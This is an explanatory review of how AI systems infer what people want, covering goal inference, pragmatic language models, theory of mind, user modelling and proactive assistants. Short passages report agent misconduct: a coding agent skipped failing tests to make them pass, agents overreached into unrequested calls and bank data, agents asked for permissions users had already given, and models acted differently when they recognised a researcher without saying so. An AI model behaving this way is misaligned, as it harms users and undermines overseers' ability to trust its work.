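# Inferring human intentions before they are fully expressed: how AI systems do it, where they fail, and what follows for safety

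## What does it mean to anticipate an intention?

Intent inference is the task of working out what a person wants from evidence that does not state it in full. People do this for one another constantly, mostly without noticing, and programmers have tried for decades to make software do it. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites dialogue programs from around 1980 that matched a speaker's sentence against known plans, and programs that generalised a procedure from a user's demonstration. The designers of those systems decided in advance which goals the software could recognise. A person can now type any request into an AI assistant, so the assistant has no fixed list of goals to match against and has to act while part of what the person wants is still unknown.

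Most such assistants rest on a *language model*, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Engineers then train the model on human ratings to make it more useful. People compare or score its answers, and the engineers adjust the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as editing files or sending messages, as well as answering. Researchers compare systems on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Where real people would be too slow or expensive, they often use a *simulated user*, usually a second language model that plays a person with a goal. In this field, probability usually means degree of belief, so it can apply to a request someone makes only once. Giving a probability of 0.8 to "she wants the old files archived" means considering that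 reading four times as likely as all the others combined.

### Intention, desire, preference, prediction

Suppose Dana, who manages a software project, has to demonstrate it to a client on Thursday morning. She wants to impress the client, and she also wants Wednesday evening free. She can hold both desires without deciding anything. Once she decides to spend Wednesday evening putting the project folder in order, she has an intention, which is a commitment to do or bring about something. Ram and colleagues take this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In his account, desires are only potential influences on conduct, while an intention settles what the person will do, resists reconsideration and constrains further plans. Dana therefore turns down a dinner that evening. She will give up her plan when she believes that the folder is in order, that she can't get it in order, or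 that it no longer matters because the client has cancelled.

Dana's liking for short file names is a stable preference. It holds across projects and years and affects how she would want many things done, but it does not commit her to doing any of them this week. A prediction of her behaviour is someone else's claim about what she will do, not a state of her mind, and it can be right for reasons unrelated to her goals.

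Suppose an assistant has logs of Dana's last twenty software demonstrations, and on the evening before nineteen of them she copied the whole project folder to a USB stick. The assistant can predict with some confidence that she will do this before the next one, but it can't tell why. The logs are equally consistent with a fear that the client's network will fail and with a company rule about backups. Checking that the software runs offline would be useful in the first case and pointless in the second. Now suppose there are no logs, but Dana mentions that the demonstration has to work even if the network fails. The assistant has her purpose but can't tell what she will do about it. She might copy the folder to a stick, install everything on a laptop, or record a video. A system's record at predicting acts is therefore weak evidence of whether it understands their purposes.

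Current designs mostly ignore the difference between wanting something and having decided to do it. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems, published between 2016 and 2026, and found that almost none of the systems separated a tentative wish from a commitment. The systems acted on whatever the user communicated. The review covers open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and it judged each system from its published description. The distinction matters because a user may express a wish clearly without being committed to it. If Dana remarks that the folder could do with a clear-out some day, an assistant may understand her completely and still be wrong to start clearing it. Ram and colleagues suggest that a system show a preview when an intention is likely but weakly held, and act when it is firm.

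### Four degrees of expression

How much an assistant has to infer depends on how much Dana has worked out about what she wants, and how much of that she has said.

On Monday, Dana's want is *not yet formed*. The state of the folder bothers her, but she has not considered whether the client should see the early prototypes in it, so she has no preference about them for an assistant to infer (philosophers dispute whether there is always an intention to find). Asking her may not help either. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), which models conversations in which people discover what they want as they go, gives the example of a user who has thought of "pet" but not yet of "cat". Asking "what type of pet?" does not help this user, who might still recognise the answer on seeing it. Two sample layouts of the folder would probably help Dana more than a questionnaire. *Position* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026)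 argues that people who have not yet worked out what they want often phrase the request as an order anyway. An assistant that carries it out at once makes decisions the user has not reached.

By Tuesday the want is *formed but unsaid*. Dana has decided that the prototypes must be out of sight but has told nobody. There is now a right answer about what she wants, and there may be some evidence of it if she has already dragged two of them into a folder named "old".

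On Wednesday she writes, "Tidy the project folder and put the old prototypes somewhere else." What she wants is only *partly said*. This is an underspecified request, one that leaves out information needed to do what the person wants. She does not care about some of the missing details, such as what the archive folder is called, as long as the name is sensible. She has a definite answer for others, such as which prototypes count as old, but has not given it. Ram and colleagues observe that designers tend to fill open details with a default that the user can change, and to ask for confirmation when the user already has an answer in mind. This is difficult to do because both kinds of missing detail look the same in the message.

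Dana might instead have written, "Get the folder ready for tomorrow, same as for Lisbon." Here she states what she wants *in words that rely on shared context*. A colleague who was at the Lisbon demonstration would understand the message fully, but an assistant with no record of Lisbon would learn almost nothing from it. Dana has no reason to notice the problem, because the message seems complete to her.

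Librarians faced a version of this problem long before AI assistants. Taylor's 1968 paper *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, based partly on taped interviews with specialist librarians, describes four levels of a reader's question: the actual but unexpressed need, the conscious need, the formal statement of it, and the "compromised" question that the reader puts to the library. Taylor carried this conceptual sketch over from earlier work rather than deriving it from the interviews, and its levels do not line up exactly with the degrees above. The compromised question adds distortion, because readers recast what they want to suit what they think the files can deliver. One request for a directory address turned into a search on molds, and an inquiry about whether a certain place existed turned into a search on rat repellents. Dana does the same if she asks for the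 files sorted by date because she assumes that sorting is all the assistant can do.

### The layers of a request

A single request also has depth, whatever its degree of expression. Dana's can serve again:

| Layer | "Tidy the project folder before the demo" |
|---|---|
| Literal instruction | Put the files in better order |
| Immediate want | A folder that looks orderly on a projector, with the right file easy to find |
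| Final goal | A client who trusts the team and signs |
| Unstated constraints | Delete nothing that has no other copy; keep the file names that the demonstration software looks for; leave colleagues' drafts alone |

An unstated constraint is a limit or requirement that a person hasn't mentioned but expects others to respect. An instruction can also have several levels of goals behind it. *ZenGen* (2026), a paper on social reasoning in language models, gives the example of writing a résumé to get a particular job, which in turn serves the goal of building a career.

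The layers can conflict. Sorting Dana's files by type follows the instruction but may break the demonstration if the software expects to find them where they were. Reasoning from the final goal helps an assistant interpret the word "tidy", since a folder that a client will see needs different treatment from one meant for the archive. But it could also lead the assistant to offer the client a discount, which might help the client to sign but which Dana has not asked anybody to offer.

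*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) offers a way to check whether a model responds to the purpose of a request or to its wording. The method takes several purposes, words each of them in several ways, and splits up the variation in the model's answers. If $m$ is the model's average response to a prompt, scored as a number, and $I$ is the purpose behind the prompt, the split has the form

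$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = \mathrm{Var}(E[m \mid I]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(m \mid I)].$$

The first term on the right is how much the answers change when the purpose changes, and it should be large. The second is how much they change when only the phrasing changes, and it should be small. A model could do well on both by interpreting requests consistently but wrongly, for example by taking "tidy" to mean "delete" under every phrasing.

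### Water in the refrigerator

The classic reply to the obvious suggestion that Dana write a better request is an exchange in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (Winograd and Flores, 1986). One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person can't see it and asks where it is. The other answers that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

The answer is true but useless. The person asking could make the question more specific. "Liquid water in a container" still includes the tray of meltwater under the freezer compartment, and "drinking water in a bottle" includes a bottle with a flatmate's name on it. "Drinking water that I may have" excludes the flatmate's bottle, but only for a listener who already knows what a name on a bottle means in a shared kitchen. Each revision adds words that take the same kind of background to understand. In a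 passage reprinted on Wikiquote's *Terry Winograd* page, Winograd and Flores argue that a serious question comes out of a background of purposes and understanding, and that an appropriate answer has to be relevant to that background. They also hold that our implicit beliefs and assumptions "cannot all be made explicit". Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, quote the exchange to make the same point about AI agents: nobody can list every caveat and exception in advance. Writing a question down has a further drawback. One of the librarians in Taylor's interviews complained that people think a question is clear once it is on paper, but paper gives them no feedback.

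If Dana names the prototypes she means, she removes one real uncertainty. The argument is that fuller wording can never remove all uncertainty, and McCarthy (1986), one of the founders of AI research, partly conceded this in *Winograd's vagueness*, a short note defending the formal approach that the book attacked. He especially liked the refrigerator question and granted that some of the book's examples caused trouble for existing formal methods. His remedy was more formal machinery, in particular logics that allow a conclusion to be withdrawn when new information arrives. Language models have since learned a great deal of everyday background from text, without anybody writing it out as rules, and a current assistant is unlikely to bring up the eggplant. But general text does not supply local background, such as which of Dana's files the demonstration software loads.

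### Reading too literally, and reading too much in

Schneier and Raghavan want to measure how often agents get this wrong. They propose a "Genie coefficient", a pun on the Gini coefficient that economists use for inequality. Their later essay, *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026), defines it as how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. This is better than their earlier definition, the gap between what a user asked for and what the system did, because a perfectly literal system would show no such gap. The standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, so human judges have to apply it. The tests would run in sealed copies of real systems with tempting shortcuts left open, and the scoring would weight each failure by the harm it would do. There is no formula yet. *The Genie Problem* (EHO Musings, 2026), a newsletter reply, objects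 that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared, and the variance method above is one such attempt. The objection is partly fair, but that method scores answers to prompts, while the proposal concerns what agents do with real tools.

The essay describes two kinds of genie. The "Dionysus" takes the words literally and returns something nobody wanted. Asked to deal with spam calls, for example, it changes the user's phone number. The "golem" delivers what the user wanted but disregards the harm it does along the way, for instance by posing as millions of buyers to get one concert ticket. In terms of the layers, the golem's failure is also closer to reading too little into a request than too much, because it gets the immediate want right but misses the unstated constraints.

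An AI system reads too much into a request when it acts on a goal or permission that the person never gave. For example, in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 served the day's stated goals and 7 went beyond them. In two of those 7, the agent phoned the airport when nobody had asked for a call and read the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. Both actions are plausibly linked to something the user wanted, which is why a system might take them.

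Users report both failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and extracted 6,623 accounts of an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. The agent acted outside the task in 7.5% of these accounts. In 1.9%, it followed the literal instruction but missed its purpose, as when a coding agent told to make failing tests pass marked them to be skipped. These percentages don't show that overreach is more common, because when the researchers asked 73 experienced users about the same categories, the number who had encountered each failure was unrelated to its ranking on Reddit. These users also rated the more severe failures as harder to notice.

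A rule that corrects one fault tends to make the other worse. An agent that follows only the literal words will skip the tests, and one free to serve the user's wider purposes may call the airport. Asking first avoids both faults, but an agent can ask too much. Mittal and colleagues also found that users complained about agents asking for permission they already had, and Schneier and Raghavan warn that a system could earn a perfect score on their measure by constantly asking the user questions and never doing the job.

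## How can a machine infer a goal from incomplete evidence?

To choose between acting and asking, an agent needs to estimate what the person wants and how reliable that estimate is. The best understood way to do both is *inverse planning*, which reverses the usual process of finding actions that would achieve a goal. The agent looks at the actions a person has taken and infers which goals would make them sensible.

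### Goals from actions

The machine first lists the goals the person might have. It gives each one a *prior*, which is the probability of that goal before any evidence comes in. It then works out a *likelihood*, which is how probable the observed actions would be if the person had that goal. Finally it multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The results form the *posterior*, the probability of each goal once the machine has taken the evidence into account. This procedure is Bayes' rule, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write it as

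$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment})\; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment}),$$

where $\propto$ ("proportional to") stands for the rescaling. The environment appears in the formula because the same act can point to different goals in different surroundings.

Suppose someone comes into a kitchen where a household assistant can prepare drinks. Based on past mornings, the assistant assigns a prior probability of 0.6 to coffee, 0.3 to tea and 0.1 to water. The person fills the kettle. Tea drinkers in this house nearly always start that way, but coffee drinkers usually don't. The person then takes down the coffee grinder.

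| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of filling the kettle | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Posterior after the kettle | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.025 |
| Likelihood of then taking the grinder | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Posterior after the grinder | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

The three products add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the first posterior, which becomes the prior for the next step. An assistant that acted after seeing the kettle would have made tea. Its arithmetic would have been correct and tea was the best guess at that point, but the guess had a 32.5% chance of being wrong. Making tea then would have been a *premature commitment*, which means acting on one interpretation while others are still likely. Whether 0.675 is high enough to act on also depends on how bad it would be to make the wrong drink,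 which the posterior doesn't measure.

The likelihoods in the table could come from watching many people make drinks. Inverse planning can do without such records, because it assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, though not always. If $V(a,g)$ is the value of action $a$ to someone with goal $g$ (for example, minus the effort still needed to reach the goal), the usual form of the assumption is

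$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V(a,g))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, V(a',g))}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and at very high values the person almost always takes the best one. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the person takes the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$.

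The value of $\beta$ also controls how much the machine learns from a single action. If filling the kettle is worth 1 more than the only other action when the person wants tea, and 1 less when they want coffee, seeing them fill it multiplies the odds of tea against coffee by $e^{\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 20 at $\beta = 3$. A machine that sets $\beta$ too high will draw a firm conclusion when somebody picks up the wrong tin by mistake, and one that sets it too low will learn little from deliberate choices.

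Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was at set points along the path. When the dot went around a wall with a gap in it, participants rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely than when the wall was solid. Inverse planning gives the same result, because a dot heading for that goal would probably have taken the shortcut.

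The best version of the model allowed the goal to change occasionally, and its predictions correlated 0.97 with the average ratings. A version with one fixed goal reached 0.82. A crude rule that picks whatever the dot last moved towards reached 0.96, so most of these mazes did not need the full calculation. The rule failed where the latest steps were ambiguous and only the earlier path favoured one goal. These correlations measure how closely the predictions match human guesses, not whether they are right about a real person's goal.

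### Detours and failed plans

Working out the likelihood of every possible course of action takes a lot of computation. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) uses existing planning software to narrow down the possible goals. The method keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions, so nobody has to write a library of typical plans in advance. But it assumes that people never waste a step, so if someone takes even a small detour, it may rule out every goal.

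Their 2010 follow-up, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaces the yes-or-no test with a comparison of costs. For each goal $G$ and set of observations $O$, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observations, with cost $c(G,O)$, and the cheapest plan that does not, with cost $c(G,\bar O)$. Then

$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\bar O \mid G)} = \exp\!\big(-\beta\,[\,c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O)\,]\big).$$

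In their example, a walker crosses a grid towards one of six places by a route that is not the shortest to any of them. After six steps, the shortest route to place A that includes those steps is about 11.2 units long, and the shortest that avoids them is 8.1. For C, the two lengths differ by only 0.8. At $\beta = 1$, the walk so far has a probability of about 0.04 if the walker wants to reach A and about 0.30 if the walker wants to reach C. The 2009 method would have ruled out both A and C.

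Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on a puzzle in which a hidden agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the program was given a tenth of the agent's actions, it always ranked the true word first, but on average six words tied for first place. With half the actions, about two words tied. Computing these exact answers took 20 minutes or more per problem on the computers of the time. A faster planner needed less than a minute, but with a tenth of the actions it never ranked the true word first.

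The cost formula and $\beta$ both treat a poor action as a random slip. But people often make mistakes because they don't plan far enough ahead, as when someone grinds coffee and then discovers that there are no filters. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) therefore models a person as planning a limited number of steps ahead, acting, and then planning again. A program with this model can infer a goal from backtracking, and even from a plan that can no longer succeed, because the person's actions are still evidence of what they wanted.

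### Goals from words

Speaking is also an action, and a listener can ask why the speaker chose these words when others were available. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners do this all the time. They assume that the speaker is being cooperative, and they work out what such a speaker must have meant. The *Rational Speech Acts* model turns the idea into three equations. For an utterance $u$ and a possible meaning $m$:

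$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto T(u,m)\,P(m)$$
$$S_1(u \mid m) \propto \exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\ln L_0(m \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$
$$L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m)\,P(m)$$

The literal listener $L_0$ keeps every meaning that the words are true of ($T$ is 1 for those meanings and 0 for the rest). The speaker $S_1$ prefers words that would lead $L_0$ to the right meaning, with a penalty $C$ for long or awkward wording. The listener $L_1$ hears the words and reasons backwards to what $S_1$ probably meant. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker favors better words, just as $\beta$ sets how strongly an agent favors better actions.

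Suppose the table holds a white mug, a white teapot and a blue mug, and the person says "Pass me the white one." For simplicity, assume the speaker uses one describing word ("white", "blue", "mug" or "teapot"), with equal priors, no costs and $\alpha = 1$. The literal listener is evenly split between the white mug and the teapot. But a speaker who wanted the teapot could have said "teapot", which fits only one object, and would say "white" only a third of the time. A speaker who wanted the white mug would say "white" half the time, because "white" and "mug" each fit two objects. The listener therefore gives the white mug a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. With $\alpha = 3$, which represents a speaker who chooses words more carefully, this rises to 0.82.

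The person's earlier actions can change the answer. If they have just opened a packet of loose tea, the listener might start with a probability of 0.7 for the teapot and 0.3 for the white mug. At $\alpha = 1$, the teapot is still more likely after the same words, at 0.61.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that combines the two kinds of evidence. Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a plan $\pi$ for both of them, carries out one part of it and asks for some of the rest. For a goal $g$, actions $a$ and an instruction $u$, the calculation is roughly

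$$P(g,\pi \mid a,u) \propto P(g)\,P(\pi \mid g)\,P(a \mid \pi)\,P(u \mid \pi).$$

A language model supplies only the last factor, the probability that someone with this plan would phrase a request this way. In one household task, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't give a number, but CLIPS infers three of each from the plates. In a puzzle with locked doors, the person asks for one red key although the route to the likely goal needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. This provides a key that a literal assistant would miss, but it also goes slightly beyond what the person asked for.

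In the door puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both the instruction and the actions, 0.55 with the instruction alone, and 0.31 with the actions alone. A hundred human participants averaged 0.67 on the same puzzles. No observer could have averaged 1, because some puzzles did not contain enough evidence to tell the goals apart. In the household tasks, CLIPS averaged 0.63 with both, 0.37 with the instruction alone, and 0.25 with the actions alone.

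An assistant that acts while inferring a person's goal can get the goal wrong if it counts its own behaviour as part of the person's plan. If it has stood still so far, for example, it will infer that the person has chosen a goal that needs no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the assistant's beliefs only on what the person does and says.

All these methods need a list of goals to compare. The door puzzles had four possible goals, and CLIPS checked each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this checking no longer works when there are too many possible goals, plans and commands. A list can also omit the true goal, and sometimes two goals would produce exactly the same behaviour.

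### What language models do instead

A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, not an explicit posterior over goals. If someone types "make me a drink", the model tends to fill in the missing details with what was usual in its training data. This often gives the same answer as inverse planning with a good prior. But defaulting to the usual case fails people who want something unusual, and the reply usually doesn't show whether another interpretation was almost as likely.

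A language model can also predict what the user will say next. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) gives examples from a model that listens and speaks at the same time. In one, when the user had said "pros and", the model's middle layers already contained "cons". The examples are selected, and the paper doesn't report how often this happens. This phrase is also easy to finish without knowing why the user wants the list.

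Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave language models a task close to inverse planning. They generated puzzles about stacking blocks, driving lorries and similar jobs, in which a simulated person has several goals, has told the model only some of them and is mistaken about the starting situation. They gave the model the person's plan, the true starting situation and the person's mistaken version of it, and asked it to name all the goals. The strongest model with full results, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 72% and 88% of the individual goals, depending on the type of puzzle, but it gave the complete list with nothing extra in only 12% to 52% of puzzles. With a slightly different prompt, the 12% score fell to 1%.

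The program chose the goals at random, so knowing what people usually want did not help, which makes this a harder test than most everyday requests. Some of the errors may also have been unavoidable, since a plan produces side effects as well as goals and the two can look alike. Still, a model that could reliably infer a goal from a plan should not do so much worse when the wording changes. None of the models asked a question unprompted.

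### Tracking what people believe

The inverse planning model that Baker and colleagues tested assumes that people see the world as it is, but often they don't. Someone who opens the cupboard where the coffee used to be probably wants coffee if they don't know that a flatmate has since filled it with tea. A machine that infers goals therefore has to keep track of beliefs too. Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*, and their classic test of it is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and a child who has watched this has to say where Sally will look for it.

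*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, even when a research assistant wrote forty new ones to rule out memorised answers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, passed the standard version but failed after small changes that removed the false belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a later survey, reports that leading models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests but still make mistakes when the tests are altered in simple ways. The worst failures come from older systems. GPT-4o scored 9% on one set of stories chosen to be difficult for models. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) cite that result in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* and add that adults sometimes fail altered versions too.

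Test scores can't show how a model arrives at its answers, so researchers also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. They often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts one property from those numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers used probes on two small models to detect a character's belief separately from what the reader knew to be true.

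Sahin and colleagues went further and changed the activations. They ran pairs of closely matched stories through Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. The model's *attention heads* are components that move information between words. The researchers copied a single head's output from one run into the other and measured how much the answer shifted, repeating this for all 1,920 heads. One group of heads, mainly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether a character's belief still matched the world. A largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer.

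Much the same heads as in the first group also mattered when the story concerned an out-of-date photograph, and when the prompt was computer code in which a copied variable kept its old value, so that group is not specific to minds. The pattern of effects across heads correlated 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code. An adjustment the researchers derived from the photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs at least as strongly as one derived from the belief stories. Transfer in the other directions was weaker, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has a mechanism just for beliefs. A general ability to track what is out of date may be enough for inferring goals, since the assistant in the kitchen has to identify the cupboard the person has in mind, by whatever mechanism.

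### What models infer about the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found that several open chatbots form internal estimates of the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status, even when the user has mentioned none of them. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, extended this to 13 attributes, including whether the user's intent is benign or hostile and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation. They asked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about the user. They then trained a code of 128 numbers, extracted from a model's activations after it had processed a conversation. When they inserted this code into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, its answers about the user were similar to the first copy's.

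They could also edit the code. In one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, editing it to change one attribute switched 78% of the answers about that attribute, compared with 13% for a random edit of the same size. But the edits were imprecise and also switched 37% of the answers about other attributes. Changing the inferred intent also changed how often the model refused requests.

The average of all the codes corresponds to a kind of default user who is male, European, middle-income and benign, although only "benign" came with high confidence. This is consistent with a system that fills gaps by assuming the usual case, but the average also depends on which conversations the researchers used. Their method recovers the answer the model would give about the user, which may be false.

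For example, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this with a pair of models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. In the Russian case, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was really a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The descriptions can contain invented details, so the team looks for recurring themes and checks them by other means.

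A model's written reasoning does not reliably show such inferences. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher, but rarely mention this in their reasoning.

### Inferring an intent without acting on it

Most of these attributes describe who the user is. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for what the user wants from a particular message. In each message, someone shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. The messages in each pair ended in the same words, and only the opening showed which response the person wanted. A probe trained on some phrasings identified the intent every time on unseen phrasings in all six open models, while a classifier that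 only counted words scored 48%, no better than chance.

In a harder version, the message gave only a context, such as a birthday present for the sender's mother or a piece for a portfolio. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word counter. Two of the models had this ability before they were trained as assistants, which suggests that the ability comes from learning to predict text.

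Three of the six models often failed to use this information when they replied. When the person wanted recognition, these models left out unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time. Kwon then adjusted their activations along a direction related to the intent, which raised the figure to between 85% and 98%. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because a probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the reply. However, in two of the models the adjustment also suppressed most of the criticism that people had asked for. Most of what people want from an assistant is also much more complex than recognition or criticism, and a reader may reasonably think that a gentle suggestion does no harm.

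The other three models mostly gave the response the person wanted without any adjustment, so the gap is not inherent to language models. Better inference would not close the gap in models that have it, because they already have the information. When Kwon gave one of the weaker models a general reminder to consider what the person was looking for, its score fell from 65% to 45%, apparently because the reminder encouraged it to offer more help. Telling the model explicitly which response the person wanted raised its score to 93%.

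## How well do current systems predict what a person will do next?

The models in Kwon's experiment had a message to interpret. An assistant that can see a person's screen could start predicting what the person will do before they ask for anything. It can also check its predictions just by waiting to see what the person does.

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns in this way. The data came from 1.9 million screenshots of 20 people's phones, taken over four weeks in spring 2021 and covering about 1,800 hours of use. A model that reads images turned the screenshots into some 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds. The predictor uses a person's last 16 actions to predict the next eight, which cover roughly two minutes of phone use.

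The predictor, LongNAP, first writes a brief guess about what the user is doing and uses it to search a memory of its earlier reasoning about the same person. It then writes a second piece of reasoning using the retrieved notes, and lists its predicted actions. In the paper's example, a researcher has just opened the reviews of a manuscript, and the first guess is that the manuscript may need revising. The memory contains notes that this person puts off writing, uses the messaging program Slack and divides work among co-authors. LongNAP therefore predicts that the researcher will look through the experiment results and then message the co-authors about the remaining work.

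During training, LongNAP makes four such attempts at each point. Another language model, the judge, compares them with what the user actually did and scores each from 0 to 1. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, and the reasoning behind the best one goes into the memory.

### What a score of 0.5 means

One recorded computer session shows how the scores work. The user watched a cricket match, switched to a dashboard that tracks machine-learning experiments, went back to the cricket, and then returned to the dashboard. A candidate sequence with the same switches but some different clicks scored 0.72. One that moved from the cricket to the dashboard but ended in the comments under a recommended video scored 0.52. A third scored 0.15 because it stayed with cricket videos and match schedules, never opened the dashboard, and finished by checking email.

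A score of 0.5 means that the prediction has the main activity right but some of the steps or their order wrong, not that exactly half of the actions matched. As with Dana's USB stick, a correct prediction doesn't show why the user took those actions.

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate copy of LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth. It reached 0.5 or more in 17.1% of cases. To measure confidence, they drew 20 predictions at each point and checked how similar they were. Among the tenth of cases with the most agreement, the figure rose to 26%. The average scores were lower than 0.5 for every method:

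| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| LongNAP | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, given relevant past actions | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, given only the latest actions | 0.26 |
| LongNAP's base model, trained to copy the user's past actions | 0.21 |
| LongNAP's base model, without extra training | 0.18 |

LongNAP outperformed the best prompted model by 39% and ordinary training on the same data by 79%. Much of this lead depends on training with data from the person whose actions are being predicted. When the researchers trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others, the lead over Gemini shrank to 13%. Routine behavior is also easier to predict. One of the two highest individual scores, 0.46, belonged to a person who used their phone almost entirely to fill in surveys, while the lowest score was 0.30.

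The same judge scored the predictions in training and in testing, so LongNAP may partly have learned to write what this judge scores highly. Two of the researchers therefore compared the methods' outputs themselves, and LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons. This supports the ranking of the methods more than it supports the 17.1%, which depends on how good a prediction must be for the judge to score it 0.5. Still, 17.1% is much better than chance, because the next two minutes could contain thousands of different actions. LongNAP would probably do better with a larger base model and more training, since its base model has only 7 billion parameters and its scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

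### From actions to statements about a person

An assistant needs more than a list of likely clicks to decide what help to offer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the General User Model (GUM), a system that reads screenshots and writes plain statements about the user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system assigns 1.0 to the statement that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, but only 0.4 to the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, because nothing on the screen shows this. As new evidence comes in, the system retrieves related statements and revises their wording and confidence. It also estimates how quickly each statement will go out of date.

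Eighteen people tried a GUM on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of the statements. They marked 76% as correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. To check the confidence figures as a whole, the researchers used the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is correct and 0 if not. Lower is better. The GUM scored 0.17 on emails, but 0.28 in a later test with five people's screenshots. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the confidence figures in the second test were poor, even though 79% of the statements were correct. Most of the error came from confidence that was too low, which is the safer direction if an assistant is going to act on the statements. There were also confident mistakes. From a phishing email, one participant's GUM inferred an interest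 that the participant did not have.

The five people in the screenshot test were using Gumbo, a *proactive assistant*, meaning one that offers or starts help without having been asked. Gumbo generates possible suggestions from the GUM and then decides which are worth an interruption. Let $p$ be the probability that the user would value a suggestion, $B$ the benefit if so, $C_{FP}$ the cost of an unwanted interruption and $C_{FN}$ the cost of withholding something useful. Interrupting has the higher expected value when

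$$pB-(1-p)\,C_{FP} > -p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{B+C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

Suppose a useful suggestion is worth 4, a missed chance to help is worth −1 and an unwanted interruption is worth −5. Gumbo should then make the suggestion when $p$ is above 0.5. If the user is giving a presentation and an interruption is worth −15, the threshold rises to 0.75. A language model estimates $p$ and all of these values. Gumbo applies the rule to each suggestion separately, and so many passed that the researchers limited suggestions to one per minute.

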